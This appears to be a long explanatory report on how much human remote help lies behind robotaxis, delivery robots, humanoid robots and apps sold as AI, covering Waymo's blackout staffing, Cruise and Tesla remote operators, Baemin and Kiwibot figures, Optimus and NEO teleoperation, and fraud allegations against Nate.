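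*Reply Comments of the San Francisco Municipal Transportation Agency* (2026) lists 42 reported incidents involving autonomous vehicles that afternoon and evening, compared with six on the previous Saturday. A stationary Waymo car held up an ambulance, which arrived 40 minutes late. Others blocked public transit and firefighters. At about 2:20 p.m., a fire crew reached the substation that had caused the power cut and found a Waymo car in the way. Between about 3 and 8 p.m., emergency dispatchers called Waymo's hotline for first responders 31 times, and one call lasted 53 minutes, most of it on hold. The city considers its figures an undercount because staff prioritized emergency work over recording incidents.

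Later accounts exaggerated the number of stalled cars. *Senator Cortese’s SB 1246 Heads to Governor, Demanding Accountability Over Autonomous Vehicles*, from the Office of Senator Dave Cortese, refers to about 1,500 stalled Waymo vehicles, nearly twice as many as Waymo had in the area. The office apparently counted stops as cars, much as Gizmodo had confused reviews with sales in Amazon's stores.

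Koopman told Fortune (2025) that the cause looked like an "operational management failure" rather than a software fault. The software could cross dark intersections and did so thousands of times. But Waymo had also designed the cars to wait for a person's response in some cases, and it did not have enough people to respond when many requests arrived at once.

Simultaneous requests matter more than the average number of requests. On an ordinary day, cars in different cities run into unrelated problems. If their requests arrive independently and keep 35 of 70 agents busy on average, the number of busy agents has a standard deviation of about 6 (the square root of 35) and would almost never reach 70.

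A blackout can cause many cars to request help at the same time. Suppose 400 of Waymo's cars are driving among dark signals and each needs a 30-second answer every two minutes. Those cars would occupy 100 agents. With fewer agents, the queue would keep growing, and the waiting cars would hold up traffic, which could lead to more stops and more requests. A fleet that needs very little human time per mile over a year can therefore still have too few agents on a single evening.

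Hiring enough agents for the worst evening would mean paying most of them to wait the rest of the year. Waymo has mainly tried to reduce the number of requests instead. It can now mark a region as having a blackout, so that cars there request fewer confirmations, and an internal alert warns staff when requests about dead signals rise suddenly. These changes should help in the next power cut but may be less useful in an emergency that raises a different question. Koopman argued in Insurance Journal's *Waymo’s San Francisco Outage Raises Doubts Over Robotaxi Readiness During Crises* (2025) that regulators should demand proof that the cars can handle an earthquake.

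### A larger fleet

Waymo has grown considerably since it gave Markey its staffing figures. In November 2026 it issued two recalls that each covered 4,488 vehicles, apparently its whole fleet (Rivers, 2026, *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day*). One concerned cars that didn't stay stopped when police signaled by hand. The other followed 11 incidents in six weeks in which cars entered closed freeway lanes. California banned Waymo's driverless cars from its freeways, and the company then paused freeway rides nationwide (Sataua, 2026, *Waymo says its robotaxis crash far less than humans*).

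As the freeway incidents suggest, a remote agent can help only if the software detects that a scene is ambiguous. If the software classifies a closed lane as open, that error does not trigger a request for help. A low intervention rate can therefore result from undetected errors as well as from good driving, so it is most informative alongside a record of crashes and traffic violations.

Waymo reportedly plans to have 20,000 cars by the end of 2027 (Claims Journal, *Waymo Plans to Quintuple Fleet To 20,000, According to Reports*, 2026). At February's ratio of cars to agents, that fleet would need about 470 agents on duty around the clock, which would take nearly 2,000 employees working 40 hours a week. To manage with 70 agents on duty, Waymo would have to cut agent time per car by 85%. The company told Markey that requests per mile had fallen materially and that it expected them to keep falling.

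The latest California data don't show that improvement, at least for long stops. Hubbard finds that the number of stops with remote assistance grew at about the same rate as miles driven between the second and third quarters. Rides fell by 3% while miles rose by 18%, so each ride required more help. Two quarters are too few to establish a trend, and hundreds of additional cars may have been driving in unfamiliar areas. Waymo apparently hasn't published a newer count of its agents.

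### Rules on remote assistance

There is no federal standard for remote assistance. The 2023 best practice is voluntary, and the office of Senator Edward J. Markey criticizes it for not identifying the safety risks that remote assistance could introduce. In its report, the office urges policymakers to set safety benchmarks before the companies expand further. According to the office, only Florida required remote operators to be in the United States as of February 2026.

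California has gone further and, since July 2026, has required companies by law to answer emergency officials' calls within 30 seconds. The state's Department of Motor Vehicles has also written rules on remote operation, which a California State Assembly hearing paper describes as part of a wider update to the department's regulations.

The first version of a bill, SB 1246, would have required one remote assistant or remote driver for every three passenger vehicles. A fleet of 3,000 cars would have needed 1,000 people on duty. At Waymo's February mileage, that would have been about 150 seconds of paid remote staff time per mile, close to the time a human driver takes to drive a mile.

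There was little evidence for such a ratio. The California Senate Committee on Transportation noted that researchers' recommendations range from one assistant for two cars to one for 12. The most recent study it cites supported one for five to seven, but the study's participants were monitoring simulated vehicles, whereas Waymo's agents only respond to requests.

The bill would also have required every assistant to work in the United States and hold a California license. The Reason Foundation's *California Senate Bill 1246 would disrupt autonomous vehicle regulatory modernization* objected that the bill imposed the same requirements on people who give advice and people who drive remotely, although their tasks are very different.

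The version that Governor Newsom signed on September 30, 2026 drops the ratio. According to the text on GovBuddy's *SB 1246* (2026), it takes effect in July 2028 and requires remote drivers, but apparently not remote assistants, to be in the United States. Waymo could keep its agents in the Philippines as long as the state regards them as assistants. Where they are allowed to work could therefore depend on who counts as a driver, which is the subject of Koopman's argument.

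The law also addresses what went wrong in the power cut. Companies must have enough communications capacity for the largest number of simultaneous remote sessions they expect, and enough staff to respond immediately to every request. During a fleetwide failure they must tell cities where their cars are. But each company works out its own maximum, and the duty to respond immediately lapses if a wider telecommunications failure cuts off the cars, as could easily happen in a major earthquake.

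## Remote driving and safety monitors at Cruise and Tesla

Cruise, General Motors' robotaxi company, drew heavy criticism in November 2023 after The New York Times reported that Cruise staff stepped in every few miles. Cruise said they only advised the cars, as Waymo's agents do. Tesla also lets its remote staff drive a stuck robotaxi at up to 10 mph. By November 2026, federal data showed five crashes of Tesla robotaxis while a person was driving them remotely. The first two stayed hidden for months because Tesla redacted its crash descriptions.

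### Cruise's figures per mile, per minute and per worker

*In a single night, self-driving startup Cruise went from sizzling startup* (Mathews, 2024) traces Cruise's fall to October 2, 2023, when a pedestrian stepped into a San Francisco street. Another vehicle hit her, and a Cruise car then ran over her and dragged her about 20 feet as it tried to pull over (Fortune, 2024). California's Department of Motor Vehicles said it received the full video of the crash only 10 days later, after asking for it, but Cruise said it had provided the video immediately. The company soon grounded its whole fleet of nearly 1,000 cars (Michigan Public, 2023).

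After Cruise's cars were already off the road, The New York Times reported that workers had intervened every 2.5 to 5 miles and that the company had 1.5 operations workers for every vehicle. Kyle Vogt, Cruise's chief executive, replied in a Hacker News comment that the cars received remote assistance 2 to 4% of the time. A spokesperson added that a session typically occurred every four to five miles and that Cruise had one assistant for every 15 to 20 driverless cars, according to Gizmodo's *Cruise Robotaxis Require Remote Human Assistance Every 4 to 5 Miles*. The cars often started a session before it was certain that they would need help.

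These figures can all describe the same operation. The table uses the midpoint of each range Cruise gave and an assumed average speed of 15 mph, or 240 seconds per mile.

| Way of putting it | Figure |
|---|---|
| Distance between sessions | 4.5 miles |
| Sessions per car per hour | about 3 |
| Help per minute of driving | 1.8 seconds |
| Share of driving time without help | 97% |
| Length of a session | about 32 seconds |
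| Help per mile | about 7 seconds |
| Paid assistant time per mile | about 14 seconds |
| Operations workers per car | 1.5 |

Cruise's labor cost depended on the 14 seconds of staff time per mile, which is about 6% of a driver's time. The other two figures give opposite impressions, since "every 4.5 miles" suggests constant rescue and "97% without help" suggests near-complete autonomy. Waymo was paying for about 11 seconds per mile in February 2026, when it ran a much larger service, so its ratio was close to the one that had embarrassed Cruise.

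The 1.5 workers per car were a bigger expense. If each worked 40 hours a week and each car drove 80 hours, Cruise was paying for 45 minutes of work per hour of driving, or 180 seconds per mile. At $30 an hour, that labor would cost $1.50 a mile, compared with about 12 cents for the remote assistants alone. Most of the workers were presumably doing other jobs, such as cleaning, charging and retrieving cars.

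Critics confused Cruise's remote operators with its whole operations staff. In *Could Cruise be the Theranos of AI?*, Marcus compared the company to a notorious blood-testing fraud and counted all the operations staff as remote operators when he wrote of "1.5 external operators for every vehicle". He also argued that no product could be profitable if it needed remote operators so often, but a 32-second session costs little. He did warn that nobody outside Cruise knew what counted as an intervention. Gizmodo's subheading described the assistance center as "helping out pretty much all the time". With 200 cars on the road, about six sessions would have been open at any moment, so the center probably was helping almost constantly, though no single car was getting help that often.

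*Cruise Reports Lots Of Human Oversight Of Robotaxis, Is That Bad?* took the opposite view, that requests for help a few times an hour affect neither safety nor commercial viability. The arithmetic supports the claim about viability as far as the assistants' wages go. The claim about safety needs other evidence, because the rate of requests doesn't show what the car would have done if no one had answered.

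Vogt had left by mid-November 2023. Nearly a dozen other executives left after him, and Cruise announced layoffs. In October 2024 GM told investors that Cruise had resumed "limited driverless testing" in Houston. Those cars still carried safety drivers, who had moved to the front passenger seat, where they could stop the vehicle. GM stopped funding the robotaxi business that December. The crash and the dispute with regulators had halted the service before the public knew the intervention figures, so its failure is weak evidence that the cars needed too much remote help.

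### How the monitors left Tesla's cars

Tesla opened its robotaxi service in Austin, Texas, on June 22, 2025, with 10 or 12 cars in a limited area. It watched the cars remotely and put a person in each passenger seat in case of trouble, according to Fortune (2025). Most invitations went to Tesla's prominent online supporters. S&P Global's headline, *Tesla launches driverless Model Y robo-taxi service in Austin with safety monitors*, described the service as driverless and also mentioned the monitors.

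Every rider could see these safety monitors, so their labor wasn't hidden, but the service saved no labor by using them. A monitor in every car works as many paid hours as a driver would. At 15 mph, that is 240 seconds of paid time per mile, more than 20 times the remote-agent time Waymo was paying for. Tesla's remote staff added to that total.

Tesla removed its safety monitors gradually. On January 22, 2026, it began mixing a few cars without monitors into the Austin fleet. Briefly's *Tesla Starts Robotaxi Rides Without Safety Monitors In Austin* reports that the company planned to increase the share of these cars over time and kept drivers behind the wheel in the San Francisco Bay Area. Tesla had expanded to Dallas and Houston by April, according to Built In's *Tesla Robotaxis*. In August, Bonk (2026) reported in *Tesla's Robotaxi fleet might finally be driving around Austin unsupervised*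 that the whole Austin fleet seemed to be operating without monitors.

The unmonitored fleet was small and kept to easier roads. One tracking site counted roughly 16 active cars in Austin, seven in Dallas and three in Houston around June. Tesla had not yet used faster routes without a person in the car, according to Electrek's *Tesla remote operator crashed a 'Robotaxi' in Houston, NHTSA data shows*. A company can remove its monitors sooner if it restricts where the cars go, so the date of removal is weak evidence of the software's ability unless we also know which roads it was driving.

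On September 3, 2026, Tesla began commercial service in Austin with the Cybercab, a two-seat car that has no steering wheel or pedals. The same day, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the federal road safety regulator, opened an audit of how Tesla had certified the car (NHTSA, *Tesla Cybercab FMVSS Certification*, 2026). Tesla then had more than 200 robotaxis without safety drivers in six cities in Texas and Florida, compared with Waymo's 4,000 or more, according to Condon's *‘A Storm of Cybercabs’* (2026).

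Later counts are higher but harder to interpret. When Engadget published *Tesla starts offering Cybercab robotaxi rides*, Texas had authorized Tesla to operate 314 vehicles without a driver, including 45 Cybercabs. *Tesla Registers 1,107 Cybercabs in Texas* (Hale, 2026) reports that Tesla had 1,107 Cybercabs on the state's list by late November, but riders had logged only 518 of them. These counts don't show how many vehicles carry passengers on a given day.

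### What Tesla's remote staff may do

Karen Steakley, a policy director at Tesla, wrote in the company's March 26, 2026, reply to Senator Markey's inquiry that remote staff connect to a car only when its software or a rider requests help. The request joins a queue, and internal software assigns it to an operator in Austin or Palo Alto.

The operator can talk to the rider, send the car guidance or change its path. The operator can also send single commands, such as a reboot, a new waypoint or a short nudge forward or back. Only if none of this works may the operator take direct control. To do so, the car must be moving at 2 mph or less and its software must grant access. The system then caps the speed at 10 mph. It also checks the connection quality and the car's condition before it accepts commands.

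Steakley cited trade secrets and did not answer Markey's questions about how often remote staff help, how long signals take or how many cars each operator covers. Markey had also asked for a description of every crash in which remote assistance played a part. Steakley's letter did not include one, although Tesla had already had two such crashes.

Aurora, May Mobility, Motional, Nuro and Waymo all told Markey that their remote staff do not drive the vehicles.

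### Five crashes with a remote driver

In July 2025 a Tesla in Austin stopped at the side of a street and did not move forward. The safety monitor asked for help, and a remote operator took over, accelerated, turned left and drove up a curb into a metal fence at 8 mph. The crash caused a minor injury, probably to the monitor, since no passengers were aboard.

In January 2026 another monitor in Austin asked for help with navigation. A remote operator took control of the stopped car and drove straight into a construction barricade at 9 mph, scraping a fender and a tire. Again, no passengers were aboard, according to Engadget's *New crash data highlights the slow progress of Tesla's robotaxis*.

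The third crash happened in Houston in May 2026, about a month after Tesla began service there. A car had stopped on a dead-end street, and while a remote operator was getting it out, the car went onto a grassy slope and hit a hidden tree stump at 2 mph. Tesla listed the driver type as remote, which it had not done in any of its 21 other robotaxi crash reports up to then.

Two more crashes with a remote operator driving have since appeared in the federal data. In *Tesla FSD and Robotxis Become Less Safe Than Humans*, a newsletter article critical of Tesla, Motorhead (2026) counts five among 43 robotaxi crashes through September and blames Tesla for all five. In four of them, the car had stopped or couldn't proceed before the operator took over. Tesla's description of the fifth gives no reason for the takeover. Tesla reported its automated driving system as engaged in all five, even though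 a person was driving. Motorhead found no crash with a remote driver in more than 2,700 reports from Waymo and Zoox.

That contrast reflects a difference in design more than in skill, because a company that never drives its cars remotely can't crash them that way. Electrek observes that every remote intervention in Tesla's crash reports ended in a collision, but this is expected because successful interventions don't produce crash reports.

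There is no figure for how often Tesla's staff drive remotely. Three of the five crashes happened after January 22, 2026, and the cars drove nearly 2 million miles without monitors through September. If an operator took the controls once every 1,000 of those miles, there were about 2,000 remote drives and 0.15% of them ended in a crash, which would mean that the cars often get stuck but the operators are competent. If it happened once every 100,000 miles, there were about 20 remote drives and 15% ended in a crash, which would mean that the cars rarely get stuck but the operators are not competent.

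The first two crashes also raise a doubt about the request system, because in both a monitor inside the car asked for help. Tesla now relies on the software or the rider to ask, so only the software can ask when the car is empty. The Houston case suggests, though, that staff can find out about a stuck car without a monitor.

### How redaction hid the remote drivers

A 2021 federal order requires companies to report certain crashes that involve automated driving. Each report has fixed fields, such as the speed and the object hit, and a written narrative. Tesla marked every narrative for its robotaxis as confidential business information and argued that competitors could use the data to judge its progress. No other operator did this for all its crashes. Washington, of the car site Torque News, counted 697 incidents that Waymo had explained and 18 Tesla filings with no explanation.

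For the first two crashes, only the narrative showed that a person was driving remotely. Anyone reading just the fixed fields would have seen that a robotaxi had hit a fixed object with its automated driving system engaged, and would naturally have blamed the software.

Journalists had to work from these fields. By February 2026 Tesla had reported 14 crashes in about eight months, according to Bloomberg Government's *Tesla’s Austin Robotaxis Report 14 Crashes in First Eight Months* (2026). Gioino (2026) reported in Fortune that the robotaxis had hit poles, trees, buses and trucks, among other things.

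In May 2026 Tesla filed new versions of its reports that included the missing narratives. Electrek's *Tesla finally reveals what happened in 17 ‘Robotaxi’ crashes* reproduces the narratives. The bus had in fact sideswiped a Tesla waiting at a red light. Another vehicle or rider ran into the Tesla in eight of the 17 crashes, and a dog did in a ninth. The software also made some mistakes, such as reversing into an electrical pole and turning into a metal chain across a parking lot entrance.

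Redaction therefore made Tesla's software look worse, because the public could blame it for driving done by people. But it also concealed that the cars had been stuck and that Tesla's staff were driving them remotely. Tesla's new openness covers only its robotaxis. Electrek's *Tracking the fatal Tesla Autopilot and FSD crashes hidden in its data* reports that, as of September 2026, Tesla was still redacting reports on crashes involving the driver-assistance software in its customers' cars.

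### Whether remote driving is a sensible backup

Tesla argues that a remote operator can quickly move a car out of a bad position, so nobody has to wait for a first responder or a Tesla employee to reach it. San Francisco's trouble with stopped Waymo cars shows why this matters. Remote driving is even more important for the Cybercab because it has no steering wheel, so a firefighter can't get in and drive it away.

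The speed limit makes delay much less dangerous. A car moving at 10 mph covers about 4 feet during the 300-millisecond delay that worried Markey's office, compared with 13 feet at 30 mph. The three crashes with published details did little damage.

One objection to remote driving is that an intruder could take control of the vehicle. Interiano told Markey that Aurora's trucks can't accept remote steering or braking, so an intruder can't control them that way. Tesla requires its operators to log in with a hardware key and encrypts the connection, which reduces this risk but doesn't eliminate it. Electrek adds that a remote driver sees less than a person in the car and can't feel how it is moving.

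Tesla makes a fairly good case for allowing remote driving, but a weaker one for the 10 mph limit. The operators hit the fence and the barricade at close to that speed, while moving cars that had been stationary. At 2 mph, the limit on Waymo's tool for moving a stopped car off a fast road, those impacts would have had about a sixteenth to a twentieth of the energy. Much of Tesla's case also depends on its claim that remote driving is rare, which outsiders can't check because Tesla doesn't give a number.

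### What "driverless" and "unsupervised" can fairly mean

A car is usually called driverless only if nobody inside is driving or ready to take over. By that standard, Tesla's cars in June 2025 and Cruise's test cars in Houston were not driverless. The 19 crashes Tesla reported with monitors aboard reflect how the software and the monitors performed together, and they leave out any crash that a monitor prevented. The 24 crashes without monitors are better evidence about the software, although other drivers or Tesla's remote operators caused some of them.

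Condon explains that "unsupervised" refers to robotaxis without safety drivers aboard, but an employee can still supervise from a following car or through a video feed. A robotaxi should be called unsupervised only if its safety does not depend on that person paying attention. An employee who could trigger the brakes from a following car would still be a safety monitor, while one who only came to collect the car after it stopped would not be supervising its driving.

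The same distinction applies to remote staff. They are supervising a car if they watch it continuously to catch its mistakes, but "unsupervised" is a fair description if they wait for requests and the car can stay safe until someone answers. Steakley's letter describes the second arrangement, whereas Fortune reported at the launch that Tesla was monitoring the vehicles remotely. Tesla has apparently not explained whether or when it stopped watching them continuously.

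The engineering standard for automated vehicles defines a Level 4 system as one that can do all the driving within its limits and reach a safe stop without human help. Motorhead concedes that a car that stops safely and then needs a remote driver to get it moving can still qualify. But the standard counts the remote person as a driver, so the car isn't driverless until the software takes over again.

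## Delivery robots and humanoid robots controlled from a distance

In 2019, workers in Colombia sent a new instruction every 5 to 10 seconds to Kiwibots, small delivery robots at the University of California, Berkeley. By December 2026, a Korean company's delivery robots were covering 99.2% of their distance in Seoul without human intervention. Humanoid robots are much less independent. Tesla staff remotely controlled its Optimus robots at a public event in October 2024, and two years later 1X's home robot, NEO, still relied on operators wearing virtual-reality headsets.

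### Why robot makers use teleoperation

Remote operators sometimes take control only because a robot is stuck. A delivery robot wedged against a curb blocks the sidewalk while the food gets cold, and an operator can usually free it sooner than a technician can reach it. Tesla makes the same argument for driving stuck robotaxis remotely.

Teleoperation also lets a company sell a service before its software can provide it. A home robot that can't load a dishwasher by itself can do so if someone controls its arms remotely. In a demonstration, remote control can make a prototype look far more advanced than it is.

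Makers of humanoids have a further reason, which is that they need recordings of movement. Chatbots learned from text that people had already written, but there is no comparable supply of recordings that match a robot's camera images to the commands that got a chore done. Companies can create them by having people do chores through the robot's body, in a loop:

1. An operator with a headset and hand controllers does a chore through the robot, such as putting a cup in a dishwasher. The robot records its camera images, the positions of its joints and the operator's commands many times a second.
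2. Staff discard the failed attempts and label the rest by task.
3. Engineers train a model to predict the operator's next command from the images and joint positions, a method called imitation learning.
4. The model controls the robot, and an operator takes over when it fails.
5. The robot records the correction. Engineers add it to the training data, train a new model and go back to step 4.

The corrections are valuable because small errors add up. If a chore takes 50 movements and the model has a 1% chance of ruining each one beyond recovery, it will finish the chore only about 61% of the time (0.99 to the 50th power). Corrections show the model what to do when a cup slips, which recordings of skilled operators rarely show because those operators seldom let one slip.

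If the loop is working, operators should spend less time per completed chore over time, without the chores getting easier or the success rate falling. The best test would run the old and new models on the same chores in homes where neither has trained. The number of hours recorded only shows that a company is collecting data. A falling intervention rate can also mislead, because a company can lower it by dropping difficult chores or telling operators to wait longer before they step in.

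### Kiwibot's operators in Colombia

Kiwi Campus, the start-up that made Kiwibots, completed more than 60,000 deliveries in two years, according to The New York Times' *Burrito Delivered by Bot, as Long as Students Don’t Trap It* (2019). Its website showed videos of the robots using computer vision to cross streets and identify obstacles, but it didn't show the workers guiding them. The San Francisco Chronicle reported on those workers in May 2019.

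The Hustle's *Human-guided burrito bots raise questions about the future of robo-delivery* summarizes the Chronicle's findings. The robots carried food an average of 200 meters at no more than 1.5 mph, so a trip took at least five minutes. At one instruction every 5 to 10 seconds, that comes to 30 to 60 instructions per delivery, or one every 3 to 7 meters. People also collected the food in town and brought it to campus because the robots were too slow to do so.

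Kiwi called its system "parallel autonomy". The name had some basis, since operators in Medellín at first controlled the robots completely but later set waypoints and left the movement in between to the software. But a person still chose the path every few meters, so this was closer to teleoperation than to remote assistance.

Kiwi had little financial reason to replace its operators. At the reported wage of $2 an hour, a five-minute trip cost about 17 cents in wages even if the operator handled only one robot. The Hustle points out that paying operators was cheaper than building an advanced lidar system, which maps a robot's surroundings with lasers. The company, now called Robot.com, still relies on remote operators. It recently signed a seven-year agreement to expand on campuses managed by the food service company Sodexo, according to Axios' *A new class of delivery bots heads to campus*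 (2026).

### What 99.2% means in Seoul

Rojas (2026), in *A delivery robot completes 99.2 percent of its route alone*, added in the headline that remote staff "still steer it through every crosswalk, jam and stuck wheel". Lee (2026), in *Baemin delivery robots complete 99.2% of journeys without human help*, and Lim (2026), in *Baemin’s delivery robots go 7,000 km a month on their own*, both attribute the percentage to a December 2 announcement by Woowa Brothers, which operates the food delivery platform Baemin. No independent study supports it. Rojas cites Lee's newspaper for the percentage but gives no source for the claim about remote steering, and Lee doesn't say where the interventions happen.

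Lee's headline is also slightly wrong, because 99.2% is the share of distance the robots covered autonomously, not the share of journeys they completed without help. Baemin's fleet of more than 20 robots covers over 7,000 km a month autonomously, which leaves about 56 km under human control, or 8 meters in every kilometer. On a 2.5 km round trip, an operator could take over two or three times for a few meters each and the robot would still reach 99.2%. If this happened on every trip, no journey would be completed without help.

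Help that involves no movement may not affect the figure. If a robot stops at a crossing and then crosses by itself after an operator confirms that the way is clear, the whole crossing could count as autonomous, and the wait adds no distance. So 99.2% is compatible with frequent human help at crossings and obstacles, as long as each episode is short.

It is hard to reconcile with Rojas's headline, though. A human share of 0.8% would be 8 meters in every kilometer. The robots work in Gangnam, a dense district whose main roads are much wider than that, and a typical route probably has more than one crossing per kilometer. If staff steered the robots over every crossing, the human share of the distance would almost certainly exceed 0.8%.

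Lee reports that operators now step in about an eighth as often per delivery as they did when the service began in February 2025, and that each operator covers more than 20 robots, up from two or three. Some of the increase in robots per operator came from no longer having operators watch every robot continuously. The system now gives them specific tasks when a robot needs help.

The software has probably improved as well. Between March 2025 and October 2026, the average distance per order rose by 17%, while the time from dispatch to pickup fell by 17%. According to 류 (2026), in *배민 배달로봇 '딜리', AI로 골목길 배우고 가상도로서 실력 검증*, Woowa Brothers trains its software on data that the robots collect on real streets. If this training works, the robots should need fewer interventions. But they also have constantly updated maps of one neighborhood, and the company hasn't shown how well they would do somewhere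 new.

### How much labor the Seoul robots save

Even with so few interventions, the service may not save much labor yet. Suppose one operator is on duty for the 14 hours a day that the robots run, and the average round trip is 2.5 km:

7,056 km ÷ 2.5 km = about 2,800 deliveries a month

420 operator-hours ÷ 2,800 deliveries = about 9 minutes per delivery

A courier on a scooter might not need much longer than that. At walking pace, steering the robots for 56 km would take about 11 of the 420 hours, so the operator is mostly waiting or doing other tasks.

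The main problem seems to be too few orders. 전 (2026), in *2~3년뒤 로봇배달 대중화⋯라이더와 공존시대 연다*, reports that Kim Byung-oh, who runs Woowa Brothers' robotics lab, said in August that use had not grown as fast as the company wanted, even with free delivery. Having to come down to the ground floor puts some customers off. Kim expects the business to be profitable with 2,000 to 3,000 robots across the country.

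On the assumptions above, each Baemin robot makes about five deliveries a day. Ohio State University's 125 robots, made by Avride, typically make about 12 each, according to Axios. If Baemin's robots were that busy, paid operator time would fall to 3.5 minutes per delivery, provided one person could still keep up. Keeping up can be difficult, as Waymo found in the San Francisco power cut. In Sacra's *Queue Reliability Powers Ground Delivery*, the robot maker Coco Robotics says that if one of the 10 robots an operator is watching stalls, and this adds five minutes to all the other orders, the service is unusable.

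Other companies' figures are hard to compare with Baemin's. *CostNav* (2025), which proposes a way to measure the economics of robot navigation, repeats Serve Robotics' statement that its robots can navigate over 80% of their environment autonomously. That figure appears to be a share of places rather than distance. Rojas reports that a new Serve model has since cut interventions by a third, but we can't tell how often humans step in without knowing the starting rate.

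### The people following the robots

Human operators have walked behind some delivery robots in Seoul. For *Is Robot Labor Labor?*, Cheon and Shin (2026) did more than 120 hours of fieldwork in two of the city's districts, following delivery robots and interviewing the people around them. Operators in casual clothes and face masks trailed the robots with phones and controllers so they could change a route, adjust the speed or fix a fault. They were expected to hide in nearby buildings while customers collected their orders, and to come out only if a customer was struggling.

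Cheon and Shin call this "staged autonomy". It is one of the clearest cases of hidden labor in robotics, because the operators deliberately hid from customers. It saves little or no labor if each robot has its own follower. Cheon and Shin don't name the companies, and nothing links the practice to Baemin.

South Korea used to require a person to accompany each robot, but the government moved to drop that requirement in 2022, according to The Asia Business Daily's *Government to Lift Delivery Robot Regulations...Removal of On-site Personnel Accompaniment Requirement*. Regulation therefore probably doesn't explain why people followed the robots, and it would not explain why those people hid.

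The robots also created extra work for shops. A café owner told Cheon and Shin that human riders come in to collect orders, but the owner has to carry a robot's order outside and load it. When an order was too big for one robot, staff split it between several. Intervention rates don't count this work or the help of passersby who push stuck robots free.

### Optimus at "We, Robot"

Tesla held its "We, Robot" event near Los Angeles on October 10, 2024, mainly to present the Cybercab. Several Optimus humanoids served drinks, played rock-paper-scissors and talked with guests. Elon Musk told the audience that the robots would walk among them but didn't say on stage that people were controlling them.

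Some guests learned of the human assistance by asking. In one widely shared video, a voice from the robot behind the bar acknowledged that a human was assisting it. Bloomberg reported a few days later that Tesla staff had remotely controlled some of the robots' actions, although the robots used AI to walk on their own.

The event was therefore decent evidence that Optimus could walk through a crowd and hold a cup, but not that it could understand a request or decide how to respond. The conversation may have impressed guests most, but it required no technology more advanced than a microphone and a speaker.

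Tesla had been more open that January, when Musk posted a video of Optimus folding a shirt and said the robot could not yet do this autonomously. The question of whether a person was controlling Optimus came up again in December 2025, when a video from a Tesla event in Miami showed one knocking over water bottles, raising both hands to its head and falling backward. It looks very much as if the robot was copying an operator who had just taken off a headset.

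### NEO in the home

In October 2025, 1X, a Norwegian-American company, began taking orders for its NEO robot, which costs $20,000, or $499 a month, with a $200 deposit. Joanna Stern of The Wall Street Journal tried it before the launch. A 1X employee wearing a headset controlled the robot, which took about a minute to fetch water from a nearby fridge and five minutes to put three items in a dishwasher. Stern saw it do nothing autonomously, though the company provided a video of NEO opening a door by itself.

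1X told buyers about the operators. Owners could schedule a session in which a 1X employee would guide NEO through a chore it hadn't learned, using the robot's cameras to see inside the home. Bernt Børnich, the chief executive, told Stern that the company needed data from customers' homes to improve the product and that buyers had to be comfortable with this. Owners would have to approve each session. They could also put parts of the home off limits and have the software blur people.

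Because of this disclosure, the labor of NEO's operators is not hidden from its buyers, though visitors to the home may not know that a stranger can see them. The privacy protections are useful but limited, since an operator can work without seeing faces but still has to see the room, including any letters or medicine left on the counter.

Doing a chore this way doesn't save labor. Most people can put three items in a dishwasher in well under a minute, so the operator spent at least five times as long on the same task. For 1X, the time makes more sense as a way to collect training data, and it will be worthwhile only if later models need much less help.

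Børnich said at the launch that NEO would do most chores autonomously in 2026, though not always well. That now looks too optimistic. In July 2026, Mielnik's *Nagrali wideo o rękach robota. Twórcy 1X NEO mieli dobry powód* still predicted that NEO would reach American homes only at the end of the year and would need operators at first. Computerra's *Гуманоиды наконец-то пришли в квартиры, но с одним неловким нюансом* (2026) reported in late October that NEO was on sale but that an operator in a headset controlled it.

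It is unclear how many customers have a NEO. Hale (2026) says in *Humanoid Robot Price 2026*, a buying guide last updated in October, that NEO ships to US homes, which conflicts with the later date Mielnik gave. 1X has apparently not published how many robots it has delivered or how much operator time each chore takes.

NEO's hands now have touch sensing and force control, but *Home robots can already walk* (Vargas, 2026) cautions that the robot still needs reliable autonomy before it can handle everyday chores. Better hands help a remote operator as much as they help the software, so it is hard to tell from a video of the hands at work which one is in control.

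### A demonstration with a specific claim

In January 2026 the American company Figure released a video of its humanoid unloading and reloading a dishwasher in a full-size kitchen. Figure said the robot, using a model called Helix 02, did the whole job in about four minutes without human intervention or resets.

Figure's disclosure is much better than Tesla's at "We, Robot". Its claim covers both the walking and the handling of dishes, and a former employee or a leaked recording could prove it false. If the claim is true, the robot completed dozens of movements in a row without making a mistake it couldn't recover from.

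Figure could have released the same video whether the robot succeeded on its first attempt or its fiftieth, so the video doesn't show how often the robot succeeds. To judge whether it could do the job in a customer's home, we would need to know how many attempts it made and whether it had trained in the kitchen in the video.

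## Software sold as AI and done by people: Nate, Presto and Builder.ai

In 2020 the founder of Nate, a shopping app, told an investor that its automation succeeded on 93 to 97% of purchases. US authorities say people were making virtually all of them. Presto, which sold voice ordering to drive-through restaurants, reported that more than 95% of orders needed no intervention, but it counted only interventions by restaurant staff. At most restaurants using Presto's own software, workers in the Philippines, India and elsewhere entered every order. Builder.ai collapsed in 2025 after overstating its sales about fourfold. Former staff contradict the well-known story that it passed off 700 engineers in India as an AI.

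### Nate's purchasing assistants

Albert Saniger founded Nate in 2018 to speed up online shopping. A customer who saw a pair of sneakers on a retailer's website could tap "buy" in the app. Nate said its AI would then pick the size, fill in the address and payment details, and confirm the order. In April 2025 federal prosecutors in New York charged Saniger with securities fraud and wire fraud, and the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) sued him the same day. Saniger has pleaded not guilty, so the government's claims about Nate are allegations.

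Prosecutors say Nate's AI could never complete purchases consistently. Nate had hundreds of "purchasing assistants", contractors who worked mostly at a call center in the Philippines, enter the orders by hand, according to *Tech CEO Charged In Artificial Intelligence Investment Fraud Scheme*, from the U.S. Attorney's Office, Southern District of New York. After a natural disaster in the Philippines left Nate with a backlog in October 2021, Saniger had an employee set up a backup call center in Romania, according to a passage of the indictment that PhilSTAR Life quotes.

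Saniger described a very different system to investors. According to the SEC's *Complaint* (2025), he called Nate "the first non-human executive assistant that can buy anything, anywhere" in his pitch deck. He told one venture fund that the average order took 10 seconds to process. An employee of another fund asked for the "failure rate today in terms of when a human needs to get involved". Saniger replied on February 28, 2020, that automation succeeded 93 to 97% of the time, and more than 99% of the time for Nate's target customers and the sites they used most.

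Within five weeks, each of the two funds had invested $4 million. Nate raised about $34 million more in the spring of 2021, bringing the total to over $42 million. That round closed in June. On June 11, an employee confirmed to Saniger on Slack that the automation rate was "essentially zero". Saniger sold $3 million of his own shares the same month.

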